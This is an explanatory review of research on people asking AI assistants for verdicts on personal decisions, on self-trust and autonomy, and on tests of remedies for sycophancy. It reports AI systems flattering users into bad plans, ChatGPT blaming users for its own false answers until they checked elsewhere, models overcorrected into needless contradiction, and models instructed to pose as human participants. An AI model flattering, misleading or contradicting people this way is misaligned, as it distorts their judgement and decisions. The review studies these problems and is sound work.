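The woman would be using the assistant as a decision-maker if she asked whether she should resign, and as a strategist if she asked what she could do about a job she disliked. A question about her notice period would fall outside the typology because it is purely factual.

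The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign each message to one of the eight roles or to none. To be cautious, they didn't count a message as oracle use if it only described a feeling or a situation, even if its author was hoping for a verdict.

Two experts then independently labelled 219 messages. Each agreed with the model on more than 70 per cent of them, while random guessing among nine labels would give about 11 per cent. The experts agreed with each other about as often as with the model, so the model's labels are about as reliable as a trained person's. Some messages are hard for anyone to classify. For example, "Help me decide" could be a request for a decision or for help in reaching one. One expert also checked 100 messages to which the model had assigned no role, and agreed on 98.

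### Oracle use in two public collections

Cheng and colleagues first applied the typology to two public collections of real messages:

- WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT models from February 2023 to May 2024. The researchers selected 60,376 English messages with some personal or subjective element, and 18 per cent of these fitted one of the eight roles.
- ThoughtTrace contains 8,526 messages that 1,058 people sent to various models, collected in 2026. In this collection, 38 per cent fitted a role.

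Oracle use depended heavily on the task. In both WildChat and ThoughtTrace, more than 90 per cent of people's messages asked for the answer itself when they wanted to understand somebody or judge whether something was right, compared with about 45 per cent when they were choosing what to do. For writing, the share was 56 per cent in WildChat and 52 per cent in ThoughtTrace.

The 90 per cent figure probably partly reflects how people normally talk. Someone who asks a friend "do you think she's upset?" wants to talk about it and doesn't expect a definitive answer. Hardly anyone would ask the friend to list several interpretations of the message. The figures for choosing are easier to interpret, because "what should I do?" and "what are my options?" are both natural questions. People asked for options slightly more often than for a decision.

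In WildChat, requests for interpretations and requests for judgements each made up a growing share of personal questions, while the share of requests for possible approaches fell. The two increases barely reached statistical significance, which is weak evidence because the researchers tracked eight roles. When they counted all the messages they had selected, including those that fitted no role, only the increase in requests for interpretations remained reliable.

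Men, people under 34 and people who used AI at least weekly had higher rates of oracle use in ThoughtTrace. WildChat has no such information about its users, and an unusually large share of its messages come from heavy users.

### Messages donated by 52 people

Public collections can't show how one person's habits change over several years. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked people to donate their own ChatGPT or Claude histories. They built a website that labelled the messages and sent the researchers only the labels. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 had enough personal conversations to qualify, and 52 completed the study. They contributed 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026.

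The share of these people's personal questions that asked for an answer, rather than for help finding one, rose over time, with a correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean a perfectly steady rise). Requests for decisions and interpretations became more common, while requests for possible approaches became less common.

The early part of this trend rests on very little data. The first three-month period contains 82 messages from three people, while the last contains 23,714 messages from all 52. Oracle use rose from 7.3 to 13.0 per cent of messages, but the first figure represents only six messages, so the rise could be due to chance. It may also partly reflect who had joined by each date rather than changes in any one person's habits.

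A separate analysis of the last two years, which leaves out that sparse early period, found more mixed results. The odds that a message asked for a decision rose by 35 per cent a year in messages about work and learning, but showed no reliable change in messages about relationships. Requests for judgements became more common in both areas. Requests for the assistant to write something from scratch became less common in both, and their odds fell by more than half each year in messages about relationships. The analysis pooled all the donors' messages, so a few very heavy users could have had a large influence on the results.

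### What the donors thought they were doing

Before seeing their results, donors reported which of the eight roles they had used AI in and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, and donors tended to underreport oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common uses, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the alternative roles. Across the group, asking the AI to decide was the most common use but came fourth in people's own reports.

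Cheng and colleagues conclude that people often don't notice their oracle use. That is plausible, especially since many donors were surprised by their results, but differences in wording could explain some of the gap between the survey and the classifier's results. The survey described the deliberator role as getting more information to make a judgement, which could easily include looking up a fact, and donors ranked it second. The classifier didn't count factual questions, and the role came second to last in its results. The survey also covered only the past six months, while the donated histories could go back years. If the researchers compared the reports with whole histories, a donor whose habits had changed might have answered correctly and still appeared wrong.

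### Whether people ask an AI for more verdicts than they ask a person

Records of use can't show why people ask for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to ask for a raise or contact a friend they had lost touch with. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. In fact, everyone talked to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in the second group the model pretended to be a person.

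People who knew they were talking to an AI made oracle requests in 20.0 per cent of their messages, compared with 11.1 per cent for those who thought they were talking to a person. About 65 per cent of the AI group made at least one such request, compared with 51 per cent of the other group.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how people perceive AI, but their data suggest that the AI group may have asked for more verdicts because the model's replies invited them. In the first message, before the model had replied, 29.7 per cent of the AI group and 26.4 per cent of the other group made an oracle request, a difference that could easily be chance. The large gap opened only after the replies began, and a model pretending to be an ordinary person replies differently from one that isn't. The researchers acknowledge that the design can't separate the two explanations.

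How people see AI may still affect whether they ask it for a verdict. Before the conversation, participants in the AI group described AI with a metaphor, and those whose metaphors were warmer or more positive were more likely to ask for a verdict. But people who already rely on AI for personal matters may also describe it more warmly, so this doesn't show that warmth causes people to ask for verdicts.

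### Whether a biased chatbot invites more oracle use

For firmer evidence that replies matter, Cheng and colleagues classified 95,405 messages from 1,015 people in the three-week trial. Ibrahim and colleagues had randomly assigned these people to different chatbots. Oracle requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent to the balanced one (called neutral in earlier sections).

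Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the difference is good evidence that a chatbot's behavior affects how people use it. But the effect is small. Each person sent about 94 messages on average, so an extra percentage point is roughly one more oracle request per person over three weeks.

The challenging chatbot had as large an effect as the sycophantic one. It contradicted people instead of agreeing with them, but both chatbots took a side. Over the three weeks, people increasingly asked the sycophantic chatbot to interpret themselves and others, and the challenging one to judge whether something was right. People who have just been told they behaved badly may well want to know exactly what they did wrong. This is some evidence that making an assistant less agreeable won't by itself stop people from asking it for verdicts.

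Oracle use rose reliably over time with the sycophantic chatbot. It also seemed to rise with the balanced one, though not reliably, so these results don't establish that it rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot.

### Whether asking for a verdict hands over the decision

The experiment with 520 people offers some evidence that asking for a verdict is linked to following it. Participants said which way they were leaning before and after the conversation, and those who had asked for at least one verdict shifted by 1.16 points on average, compared with 0.89 for the rest. But undecided people are probably more likely both to ask for a verdict and to change their minds, so the request may not have caused the extra shift.

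The AI group asked for verdicts more often but didn't shift more. This doesn't rule out that asking makes people easier to influence, because the experiment couldn't have detected the expected difference between the groups. The share of people who asked for a verdict was only 14 percentage points higher in the AI group, so even if asking caused the whole extra shift of 0.27 points, the groups would have differed by only about 0.04 points.

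People can also value an AI's opinion without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to a person or receiving no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the AI gave its opinion more often, but average donations did not differ between the groups. The averages could hide some people giving more and others giving less, and deciding on a donation is different from deciding whether to leave a job. In the UK trial, by contrast, most people reported following the chatbot's advice.

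The Claude records provide stronger evidence in some cases because the ratings were based on the whole conversation. If a user asks what to say, replies "I'll send this" and returns for the next message, we can reasonably infer that Claude is making some of the choices, whereas a single question is much weaker evidence of that.

Neither set of records shows what happened before the conversation. If the woman asked an assistant to write her resignation letter and sent it unchanged, Cheng and colleagues' classifier would record a ghost-writing request, whether she had first thought of resigning that evening or had spent two years deciding.

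## Self-trust and personal aspirations in argument and in users' accounts

A woman who asks an assistant to write her resignation letter may just want to save an hour, or she may doubt that she could decide to send it without help. The two cases differ in self-trust, a person's justified readiness to rely on their own perception, judgement and decisions. Conversation records rarely show whether a user has self-trust, so the case that AI advice damages it rests mostly on philosophical argument and on what users say about themselves.

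### What self-trust is and why autonomy needs it

The philosopher Trudy Govier argued in *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993) that nobody can be autonomous or have self-respect without trusting themselves. On her account, people who trust themselves have a positive sense of their own motives and competence, are willing to depend on themselves, and accept that this leaves them vulnerable.

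Autonomy here means reflecting on what one believes and values, and acting on the result. Someone could reflect well and still fail to act because she doesn't trust her conclusion. If the woman with the insurance job decides after two years that she should leave, but drops the idea whenever anybody questions it, her thinking has done her little good.

*Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy* (McLeod, 1999) develops Govier's account using patients' experiences. One patient, whom McLeod calls Lee, had a history of trauma and asked before an operation how many people would be in the room. Her doctor said three, but when Lee was wheeled in she counted eight, and she begged the anaesthetist to knock her out. Nobody forced her to stay, and she later wished she had got up and left. McLeod argues that Lee couldn't trust herself at that moment to stand up for what she valued, partly because the clinic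 had already labelled her a problem for speaking up.

People can also trust themselves too much. McLeod therefore treats self-trust as a skill that people learn by acting on their judgement and adjusting to the results and other people's reactions. Self-trust is justified when this process usually gives people an accurate idea of what they can do.

Self-trust can be justified and still be mistaken, and so can self-distrust. McLeod mentions the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband nearly convinces his wife that she is mad by controlling everything around her. An over-agreeable assistant could instead lead a user to trust herself too much. If she normally gets honest reactions from friends and colleagues, and an assistant praises one bad plan, her confidence in it may be reasonable but wrong. But if the assistant becomes her main source of reactions, she no longer has a reliable way to judge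 herself, and her self-trust isn't justified even when a plan happens to be good.

Philosophers would disagree about whether this reduces her autonomy. As McLeod explains, most theories require only that people control which values and beliefs guide their choices, and a flattered person who reflects and endorses her choice could meet that requirement. McLeod thinks autonomy also requires that people's choices tend to move them towards their goals, for which they need some accurate knowledge of their abilities.

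The philosopher Tanesini distinguishes confident optimism, a healthy form of trust in one's own intellect, from arrogant, timid and servile forms. A chatbot's flattery seems more likely to encourage the arrogant form, and its confident verdicts the servile one. But Tanesini traces each form to a person's self-esteem, which presumably developed long before they used a chatbot.

### How regular deference could wear it down

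Cheng and colleagues argue that using AI as an oracle may weaken people's capacity for judgement, because it removes practice at sitting with ambiguous situations and reaching a view of their own. Together with McLeod's idea that self-trust is a skill, this suggests a loop:

1. The woman asks an assistant to decide for her, so she gets less practice at working out what matters to her.
2. She learns less about her own judgement. If things go well, the assistant was right, and if they go badly, the assistant was wrong. She never settled on an answer of her own that events could have tested.
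3. When the next hard question comes, she has little recent evidence that she decides well, and she doubts herself more.
4. She asks the assistant sooner, and the loop starts again.

This can happen even with good advice, which might strengthen the loop by giving her a better reason to defer.

A woman whose assistant always approves still makes her own decisions, but she hears the same thing whether she decides well or badly. She may come to trust herself too much, and then too little if she finds out how easily the assistant approves.

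The third step is the weakest. People can rely on an accountant for decades without coming to doubt their judgement about their marriages. Doubt may also come first and lead people to ask for verdicts, in which case their use of the assistant is a symptom of the doubt. The argument also applies only to a habit of deferring on things that matter. McLeod accepts that autonomous people sometimes decide badly or lazily, and she doesn't think autonomy is at stake in choices like having spaghetti for dinner.

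### How advice can build it

People have always consulted others about their lives, and good advice can strengthen self-trust. McLeod's own account supports this reply, because she thinks introspection alone is a poor way to gain self-knowledge. A friend could point out that the woman has idealised every job she didn't have, which she might never have noticed herself.

*Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy* (2023) argues that autonomy requires appropriate trust in others. Autonomous people treat themselves as answerable for their commitments, so they have to be open to outside criticism, which also exposes them to manipulation. On this view, a person who refused all advice would be less autonomous than one who listened. An assistant that merely agrees with people gives them no outside criticism to consider.

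McLeod also offers a way to tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice. If a strong current carries a canoe safely through a maze of rocks, the person in it hasn't steered. Likewise, people who reach their goals mostly through other people's efforts are hardly directing their own lives, but people who have had help developing their abilities may be directing theirs fully. An assistant could help the woman develop her abilities by asking what she would regret most and making her defend the answer, or it could tell her what to do.

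Even a verdict can help a person by giving her something to react to, as a coin toss can. Cheng and colleagues think that people who consulted oracles also benefited from putting their question into words. They cite a study in which an AI system made guesses about its users, who reflected on their lives whether or not the guesses were right.

The comparison with older advisers works better for occasional questions than for constant ones. A traveller to the oracle at Delphi had the whole journey to think about what to ask, while someone with a phone can ask an AI twenty times a day, and before she has formed any view.

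### Values a person doesn't have yet

These arguments depend on the woman having values she could consult if she trusted herself, but on some questions she may not have formed them yet.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people work towards values they don't yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love classical music. The student sees enough in the music to enrol but doesn't love it yet. Her reasons are provisional, in that she might bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony while hoping that one day she won't need to. Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value they already understand, such as money or status.

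L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. People often make decisions by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would like it. Paul argues that this fails for transformative choices, because people can't know beforehand what the outcome will be like and the experience may change their preferences. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

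Critics reply that people can learn from how similar choices turned out for others. Paul worries that someone who decided purely on such evidence would be leaving her own perspective out of one of the most personal choices of her life. Callard instead objects that Paul puts too much weight on the moment of choosing, because people usually acquire new values gradually and can learn along the way.

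The woman enjoys repairing a chair on a Saturday. She doesn't know what it would be like to depend on repairs for her rent, or whether after three years she would care less about her salary and more about the quality of her work.

This makes her hard to advise, because an adviser that affirms her present preferences treats them as settled. If she says she is a cautious person who needs a regular salary, an assistant that agrees and plans around that will help her improve the life she already has. That may be what she wants, but if she was hoping to become less cautious, the assistant has given her a reason to stay as she is. An assistant that remembers months of her conversations could make this worse, because everything it has stored describes the person she has been.

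The adviser would also be wrong to tell her confidently that she would thrive as a furniture repairer, or that she isn't suited to it. The adviser would have to know what she will care about after years of doing the work, which she doesn't know herself.

An adviser can still tell her how repairers spend their days, or how many give up. Callard argues that people acquiring a value often need help from someone who already understands it, so the most useful advice might be to find a repairer who would look at her work. Many decisions are simpler. If she wants the same job with a better manager, she already knows what she values, and ordinary advice is enough.

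### What a year's trial is worth

The woman could also find out by trying the repair job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her present job is worth 6 points a year to her and she is planning for ten years. The repair job is equally likely to be worth 9 points a year or 1. She would know which after a year, and could then return to her old job.

| What she does | Total if repairs are worth 9 | Total if repairs are worth 1 | Average |
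|---|---|---|---|
| Stays for ten years | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Does repairs for ten years, whatever happens | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Tries repairs for a year, then chooses | 90 | 55 | 72.5 |

The repair job is worse on average, at 5 points a year, so an adviser who compared only the two averages would tell her to stay. But while she would lose 1 point on average in the trial year, she would have a 50 per cent chance of gaining 3 points a year for the next nine years. Staying would therefore leave her 12.5 points worse off on average than trying the repair job.

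Trying can be worthwhile even when a good adviser is against it. Suppose an assistant correctly predicts whether she will love the work four times out of five. If it tells her to stay, there is still a one in five chance that repairs are worth 9 to her. A trial would be worth 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 55, or 62 points, which is still more than 60. If she follows the advice, neither she nor the assistant will learn whether it was wrong.

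Agreement can also end the search too early by encouraging her to stay with a poor option. If she finds that repairs are worth only 1 point a year, but an assistant keeps praising her courage and she carries on for ten years, she will end up with 10 points instead of 55.

The value of the trial depends heavily on whether she can return to her old job. If she quit and could afterwards find only work worth 3 points a year, the trial would average 59, slightly less than staying. Unpaid leave would therefore be worth a lot to her.

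The example also leaves out the problem Paul raises. It measures both jobs on one scale that never changes, and it assumes a year is long enough. If she would come to love the work only in her third year, she would go back too soon after a one-year trial.

### An experiment on advice during a search

Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, tested how advice affects a search of this kind, although their adviser was a learning algorithm, not a chatbot. They analysed data from 587 people in the UK who chose repeatedly among ten boxes. Each box gave points that varied around its own hidden average, and participants earned more money for more points. Everyone did three tasks of 70 choices alone, then three more either alone or with a recommendation before each choice.

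The algorithm recommended the box with the highest score:

score = estimated average payout + bonus × uncertainty about that estimate

A low bonus makes the algorithm keep suggesting boxes that have paid well, while a high one makes it suggest boxes that people have rarely opened. The researchers tried three bonus levels.

| Advice | Switches between boxes, per task | Average points per choice |
|---|---|---|
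| None | 22.3 | 58.9 |
| Low bonus | 14.6 | 60.4 |
| Medium bonus | 16.7 | 60.8 |
| High bonus | 26.0 | 60.0 |

The advice made people search less and earn more when the bonus was low or medium, but didn't reliably change either result when it was high. Searching less helped, probably because people without advice tend to explore at random and keep opening boxes when it isn't worthwhile. So advice that shortens a search isn't necessarily harmful.

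Participants chose the recommended box about 39 per cent less often when the bonus was high than when it was low. Some of that gap is expected because the low-bonus algorithm often recommended the box they would have chosen anyway. But Bao and colleagues concluded that people were also more willing to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did, possibly because they saw its consistency as a sign of expertise. If people react to chatbots the same way, an assistant that tells the woman to stay every time she asks may seem more expert than one that suggests an evening class one week and a day in a workshop the next.

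Choosing a box differs from choosing a career in ways that favour the algorithm. The algorithm had data on every payout, and a point was worth the same to everyone. The woman's assistant has no record of how her Saturday in the workshop went unless she tells it, and work that is worth 9 to her might be worth 2 to her sister. The experiment therefore can't show whether AI advice narrows the careers or ways of life that people consider. To find out, researchers could list the options people were considering before and after months of AI advice, and compare any change with that in people who had no AI adviser. Cheng and colleagues warn that people who defer to the same few AI systems may make similar choices, but they didn't test this.

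### How the donors reacted to their own records

Fifty-two people donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues and saw charts of how often they had asked an AI to tell them what to think or do. Nearly all accepted the charts as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. When asked about their overall use of AI, 23 said they used it more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 wanted to use it more.

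The donors also described one change they would make. Most commonly, 19 of them said they would rely less on AI for answers of this kind. Sixteen of the 19 planned to change how they made decisions, for example by following their instincts, and three planned to change how they worded their requests. Seven of the 52 wanted to expand their use of AI, and six planned no change.

Some donors commented on self-trust. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" and blamed "decision overwhelm". Another said they asked so often because "I doubt myself a LOT". A third turned to AI for decisions when stressed or facing big choices, and went back to working things out alone once life settled.

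These comments fit the loop of doubt and deference, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people who already doubt themselves ask for more verdicts. The donor who deferred only under stress did so less as the stress eased, which is evidence against the idea that the loop always gets stronger.

The setting may have made the donors more critical of themselves. The researchers avoided mentioning harms, but their charts contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and the first label is unflattering. All the donors regularly used AI for personal matters. Nobody checked later whether the 19 had kept to their intentions.

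Most donors also didn't want an assistant that refused to give direction. When asked how it should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between telling them what to do and helping them reach their own conclusion. Another 22 leaned towards being helped, and 6 towards being told.

### What ChatGPT users say about its agreement

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied discussions on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from 54,014 users. They read relevant discussions and grouped them by theme. To protect the users, they paraphrased what people wrote.

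One user's account closely matches the risk of trusting oneself too much and then too little. ChatGPT's praise had convinced them that their project would succeed. When they came to see the praise as deliberately designed, they felt foolish for having believed it, lost all motivation and gave up the project. They wrote that they could no longer tell what was real. By then they had no feedback they trusted enough to find out whether the project was any good.

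Other users seem to have kept their own judgement. One who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed bad business ideas to it, and it supported them all. Several had learned to skip the compliments and read only the content.

Some users valued the AI's agreement and said it had helped them recognise abuse, criticise themselves less or get through a crisis. A person who has learned to dismiss their own perceptions might need to hear that those perceptions are reasonable, and hearing this could restore some justified self-trust. But a forum post can't show whether the user's perceptions were accurate.

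Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behavior and about 9 per cent expressed negative ones. These figures are rough because they come from counting emotional words, which can miss what a writer meant. They also cover only people who chose to post on one forum, in discussions the researchers found by searching for words like "flattery".

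*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) analyses the same collection, so it adds examples but no independent confirmation. One user described a partner who sought constant reassurance from ChatGPT and wanted it to confirm that he was making good choices about food. When his therapist told him to stop, he became angry and talked of cancelling his next appointment. This looks like the habitual deference described in the argument, but the account comes from his worried partner, and he said that ChatGPT was helping him cope.

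Another user told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague, and it validated every suspicion. The user later realised on their own that they had been reading too much into things, and that following the advice would have started a real quarrel.

Noshin and Sultana report that ChatGPT also made users doubt themselves by disagreeing with them and blaming them for the disagreement, which they consider a neglected problem. Some users said that when they corrected a false answer, ChatGPT told them they had misunderstood. It kept sending one user links to a mental health crisis line during such an argument, and admitted its mistake only after the user had checked the facts with Gemini. A few posts describe friends who developed delusions, which is a different and more serious harm than losing confidence in one's decisions.

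Some users also said that AI helped them think. One neurodivergent user said that ChatGPT helped them gather scattered thoughts, make sense of them and explain them to other people. They admitted to a kind of dependency, but felt that critics underestimated how hard each day had been without it. By McLeod's standard, it matters a lot whether this person is getting better at organising their thoughts or only has a tool that does it for them, but they don't say which in the post.

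### Testimony and measurement

In these accounts, some people connect their use of AI with doubt about their own judgement, and others feel it has made them stronger. The accounts don't show how common either experience is, and people can't know how much they would trust themselves today if they had never used a chatbot.

Researchers have hardly measured lasting loss of self-trust. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues came closest, but it lasted only five days, a short time to lose a skill built up over decades.

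A longer trial would also have to test people's judgement as well as their trust in it. Otherwise, a woman whose assistant had flattered her for a year might score higher even if her decisions had become worse.

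## Tests of remedies

Most tests of remedies measure an assistant's replies, not their effect on the people who read them. Researchers can find out in days whether a new instruction makes a model flatter less or give fewer verdicts, but they would need months to learn whether its users then decide better or trust their own judgement more.

### Telling the model what the user wants

Cheng and colleagues tried to make models' replies less "oracular", meaning less likely to supply the interpretation, decision or wording for the user. For example, if someone asks whether to do a PhD, an oracular reply recommends doing one, with or without evidence. A non-oracular reply might describe PhD programmes, or offer support and encourage the user to reflect.

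Their simplest intervention added a description of the user's goal to each question. The description said that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves (self-discovery), to get an answer as quickly and directly as possible, or to build lasting understanding. The researchers tested three closed models, which only their developers can modify (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and four smaller models that anyone can download and retrain. Describing the goal as self-discovery consistently made replies less oracular, and describing it as a fast answer made them more so. The learning goal reduced oracular replies slightly.

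In a second version, the model first chose which of the three goals the user probably had before replying. The closed models chose "a fast answer" as the goal for 49 to 58 per cent of the questions, and the open models for 0 to 8 per cent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the closed models gave more oracular replies. Nobody asked the people who wrote the questions what they wanted, so the closed models may often have been right about the goal.

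A vaguer instruction, to infer the user's most plausible long-term goals before replying, didn't reliably reduce oracular replies. A model could presumably infer that the woman with the insurance job wants a more satisfying life and still tell her to resign.

### Training on pairs of replies

An instruction works only if somebody adds it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also retrained the four open models with direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model:

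1. They collected about 8,500 questions that a model had originally answered with an oracular reply, and set aside about a fifth of them for checking and testing.
2. For each of the 6,821 training questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a less oracular reply. This gave them pairs consisting of a new, preferred reply and the old one.
3. They trained each model to make the new reply more likely and the old one less likely, relative to how likely the model had found each reply before training.
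4. They tested the retrained models on 903 questions that they hadn't used in training.

The third step uses a score for each pair:

score = β × [log(new reply's probability now ÷ before) − log(old reply's probability now ÷ before)]

The score starts at zero. It rises to β × log 3 if the new reply becomes one and a half times as likely and the old one half as likely. The constant β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behavior. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the score into a probability that the new reply would be preferred, and training raises that probability.

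Retraining the models reduced oracular replies about as much as prompting did. But training changes the default for everyone, including people who want a quick answer.

### The cost in rated quality

A reward model gave the lowest quality ratings to the models that became least oracular. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which the reward model scored lower because they were less immediately helpful.

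Some of this drop in quality may come from how the researchers measured it. If the woman asks whether to resign and the assistant asks how she would feel about a year without a salary, the question helps her little until she answers it. But a small model trained to hold back its opinion may also give worse advice, and the reward model's score doesn't separate these two effects.

The researchers also randomly divided 198 human raters into two groups and showed each rater ten questions, each with an original reply and a less oracular one. One group chose the reply they would prefer, and picked the less oracular one 46 per cent of the time. The other group chose the reply they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation, and picked the less oracular one 53 per cent of the time.

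Both results are close to an even split. The 53 per cent could be due to chance, because it only just passed a statistical test that appears to have treated all the choices as independent, although each rater made ten. The seven-point gap between the groups is more reliable, but nearly half the choices in the second group still favoured the oracular reply. Some raters may have wanted a verdict to react to, or the retrained models' replies may have been poor. The raters were also judging replies to other people's questions and had no decision of their own to make.

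### Telling the model not to flatter

Developers and users can also simply tell a model not to be sycophantic. To test this, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how much a model's answer depends on which answer the user suggests:

score = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when the user suggests yes ÷ share when the user suggests no)

If a model answers yes to 60 of 100 questions when the user suggests yes, and to 30 when the user suggests no, the ratio is 2 and the score is 0.3. A score of zero means the suggestion has no overall effect, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user. Many other tests can't detect contradiction because, as *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out, they measure only how much a model gives in to the user and treat zero as the best result.

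Bhalla and Gligorić gave six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models but made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more. The instruction made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to disagree with the user. It worked least well when the user sounded certain, which was also when sycophancy was strongest.

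Making the model consider the opposite suggestion worked better. The researchers gave each model ten worked examples. In each one, the model identified what the user was suggesting, considered how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reasoned from general knowledge, answered as if the user had suggested nothing, and then gave a final answer. This brought most scores close to zero. When users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02.

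It overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users. The model's score of −0.37 means it answered yes only about 42 per cent as often when the user was certain of yes as when the user was certain of no. Such an assistant would be more likely to tell the woman to stay if she sounded sure about leaving, whatever her savings were.

### Turning a statement into a question

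Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested how the wording of a user's message affects sycophancy. They took 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships and health, and rewrote each as statements of differing certainty. Three models replied to all the versions, and two language models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored higher, especially when the statements included "I believe" or "I am convinced".

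The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering. In the one-step version, the same model rephrased the statement and answered it. In the two-step version, a separate model did the rephrasing, so the answering model never saw the original. Their estimates imply the following reductions in the odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with a model that simply repeated the statement and answered it:

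| Change | Reduction in the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Rephrasing and answering in one step | 62% |
| Rephrasing with a separate model | 81% |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction did.

Some of the measured benefit of asking a question may come from how replies were scored, because a bare question states no view for the reply to agree with. The prompts were also synthetic, and each conversation lasted a single turn. Dubois and colleagues warn that rephrasing could subtly change what users meant, produce evasive replies when they need clear guidance, or remove reassurance they need.

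Rephrasing a statement as a question can also encourage the assistant to make the user's decision. If the woman's "I'm convinced it's time to resign" becomes "Is it time to resign?", the assistant has less reason to agree with her, but it is now being asked for a verdict. The rephrasing would probably work better for her with the self-discovery instruction, though neither team tested the two together.

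### Needless contradiction

Other models have overcorrected as Claude Haiku did. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model gave a wrong answer and the user then offered valid information. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted the information only 27 to 47 per cent of the time. Models trained with a method that rewarded better reasoning accepted it 65 to 80 per cent of the time. The models were old and the questions had known answers, but the study shows that a model can learn to distrust users rather than assess what they say.

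*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across several kinds of training and prompting. Interventions that stopped models from yielding to unsupported pressure often made them worse at changing an answer when the user supplied real evidence. The two behaviors seem to depend on overlapping parts of the network, which would make it hard to remove one without the other. If the woman told an overcorrected assistant that her employer had offered her unpaid leave, it might treat the news as more pressure and repeat its earlier advice.

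The counterfactual method in *SWAY* shows that this trade-off isn't inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still adjusted its answers when Bhalla and Gligorić gave it evidence for or against a claim. They ran this check on only one model, and with one-word answers.

In personal advice, needless contradiction is harder to detect because there is often no correct answer to check the reply against. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a training method that uses the judgements of simulated stakeholders in place of a correct answer. This method suits a quarrel better than a career decision. A simulated manager might object to an unfair accusation in the woman's resignation letter, but simulating other people can't show how much security she wants.

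### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published rules on sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has included a rule against it since February 2025. The models shouldn't change their factual answers to match a user's stated opinion, and they should act as a firm sounding board when a user asks for criticism. On subjective questions, they can explain their reasoning and assumptions. In October 2025, OpenAI added that its models should support people's ties with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

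Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their reliance on the model. Reliance is acceptable under the constitution if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. The constitution also says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and it describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

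Written rules against sycophancy don't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI already had such a rule when it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. In March and April 2026, after Anthropic had published its constitution, the company's own classifier still detected some sycophancy in a quarter of the conversations where people sought relationship guidance.

Newer models seem to flatter less. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 gave oracular replies more often than the other models they compared directly. The Model Spec allows direct answers, so this isn't a breach. None of these studies graded replies against OpenAI's or Anthropic's full rules, so their results on particular tests don't show how often the models comply with those rules.

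### Forming a view first, and waiting

Users can decide what they think before they see the advice, which requires no change to the models. The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think*, which Cheng and colleagues cite in support of adding friction to AI systems. People chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

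The meal task had correct answers, so it doesn't show that the same habit improves a decision about a job. But unlike most of the tests of models, it measured what people chose.

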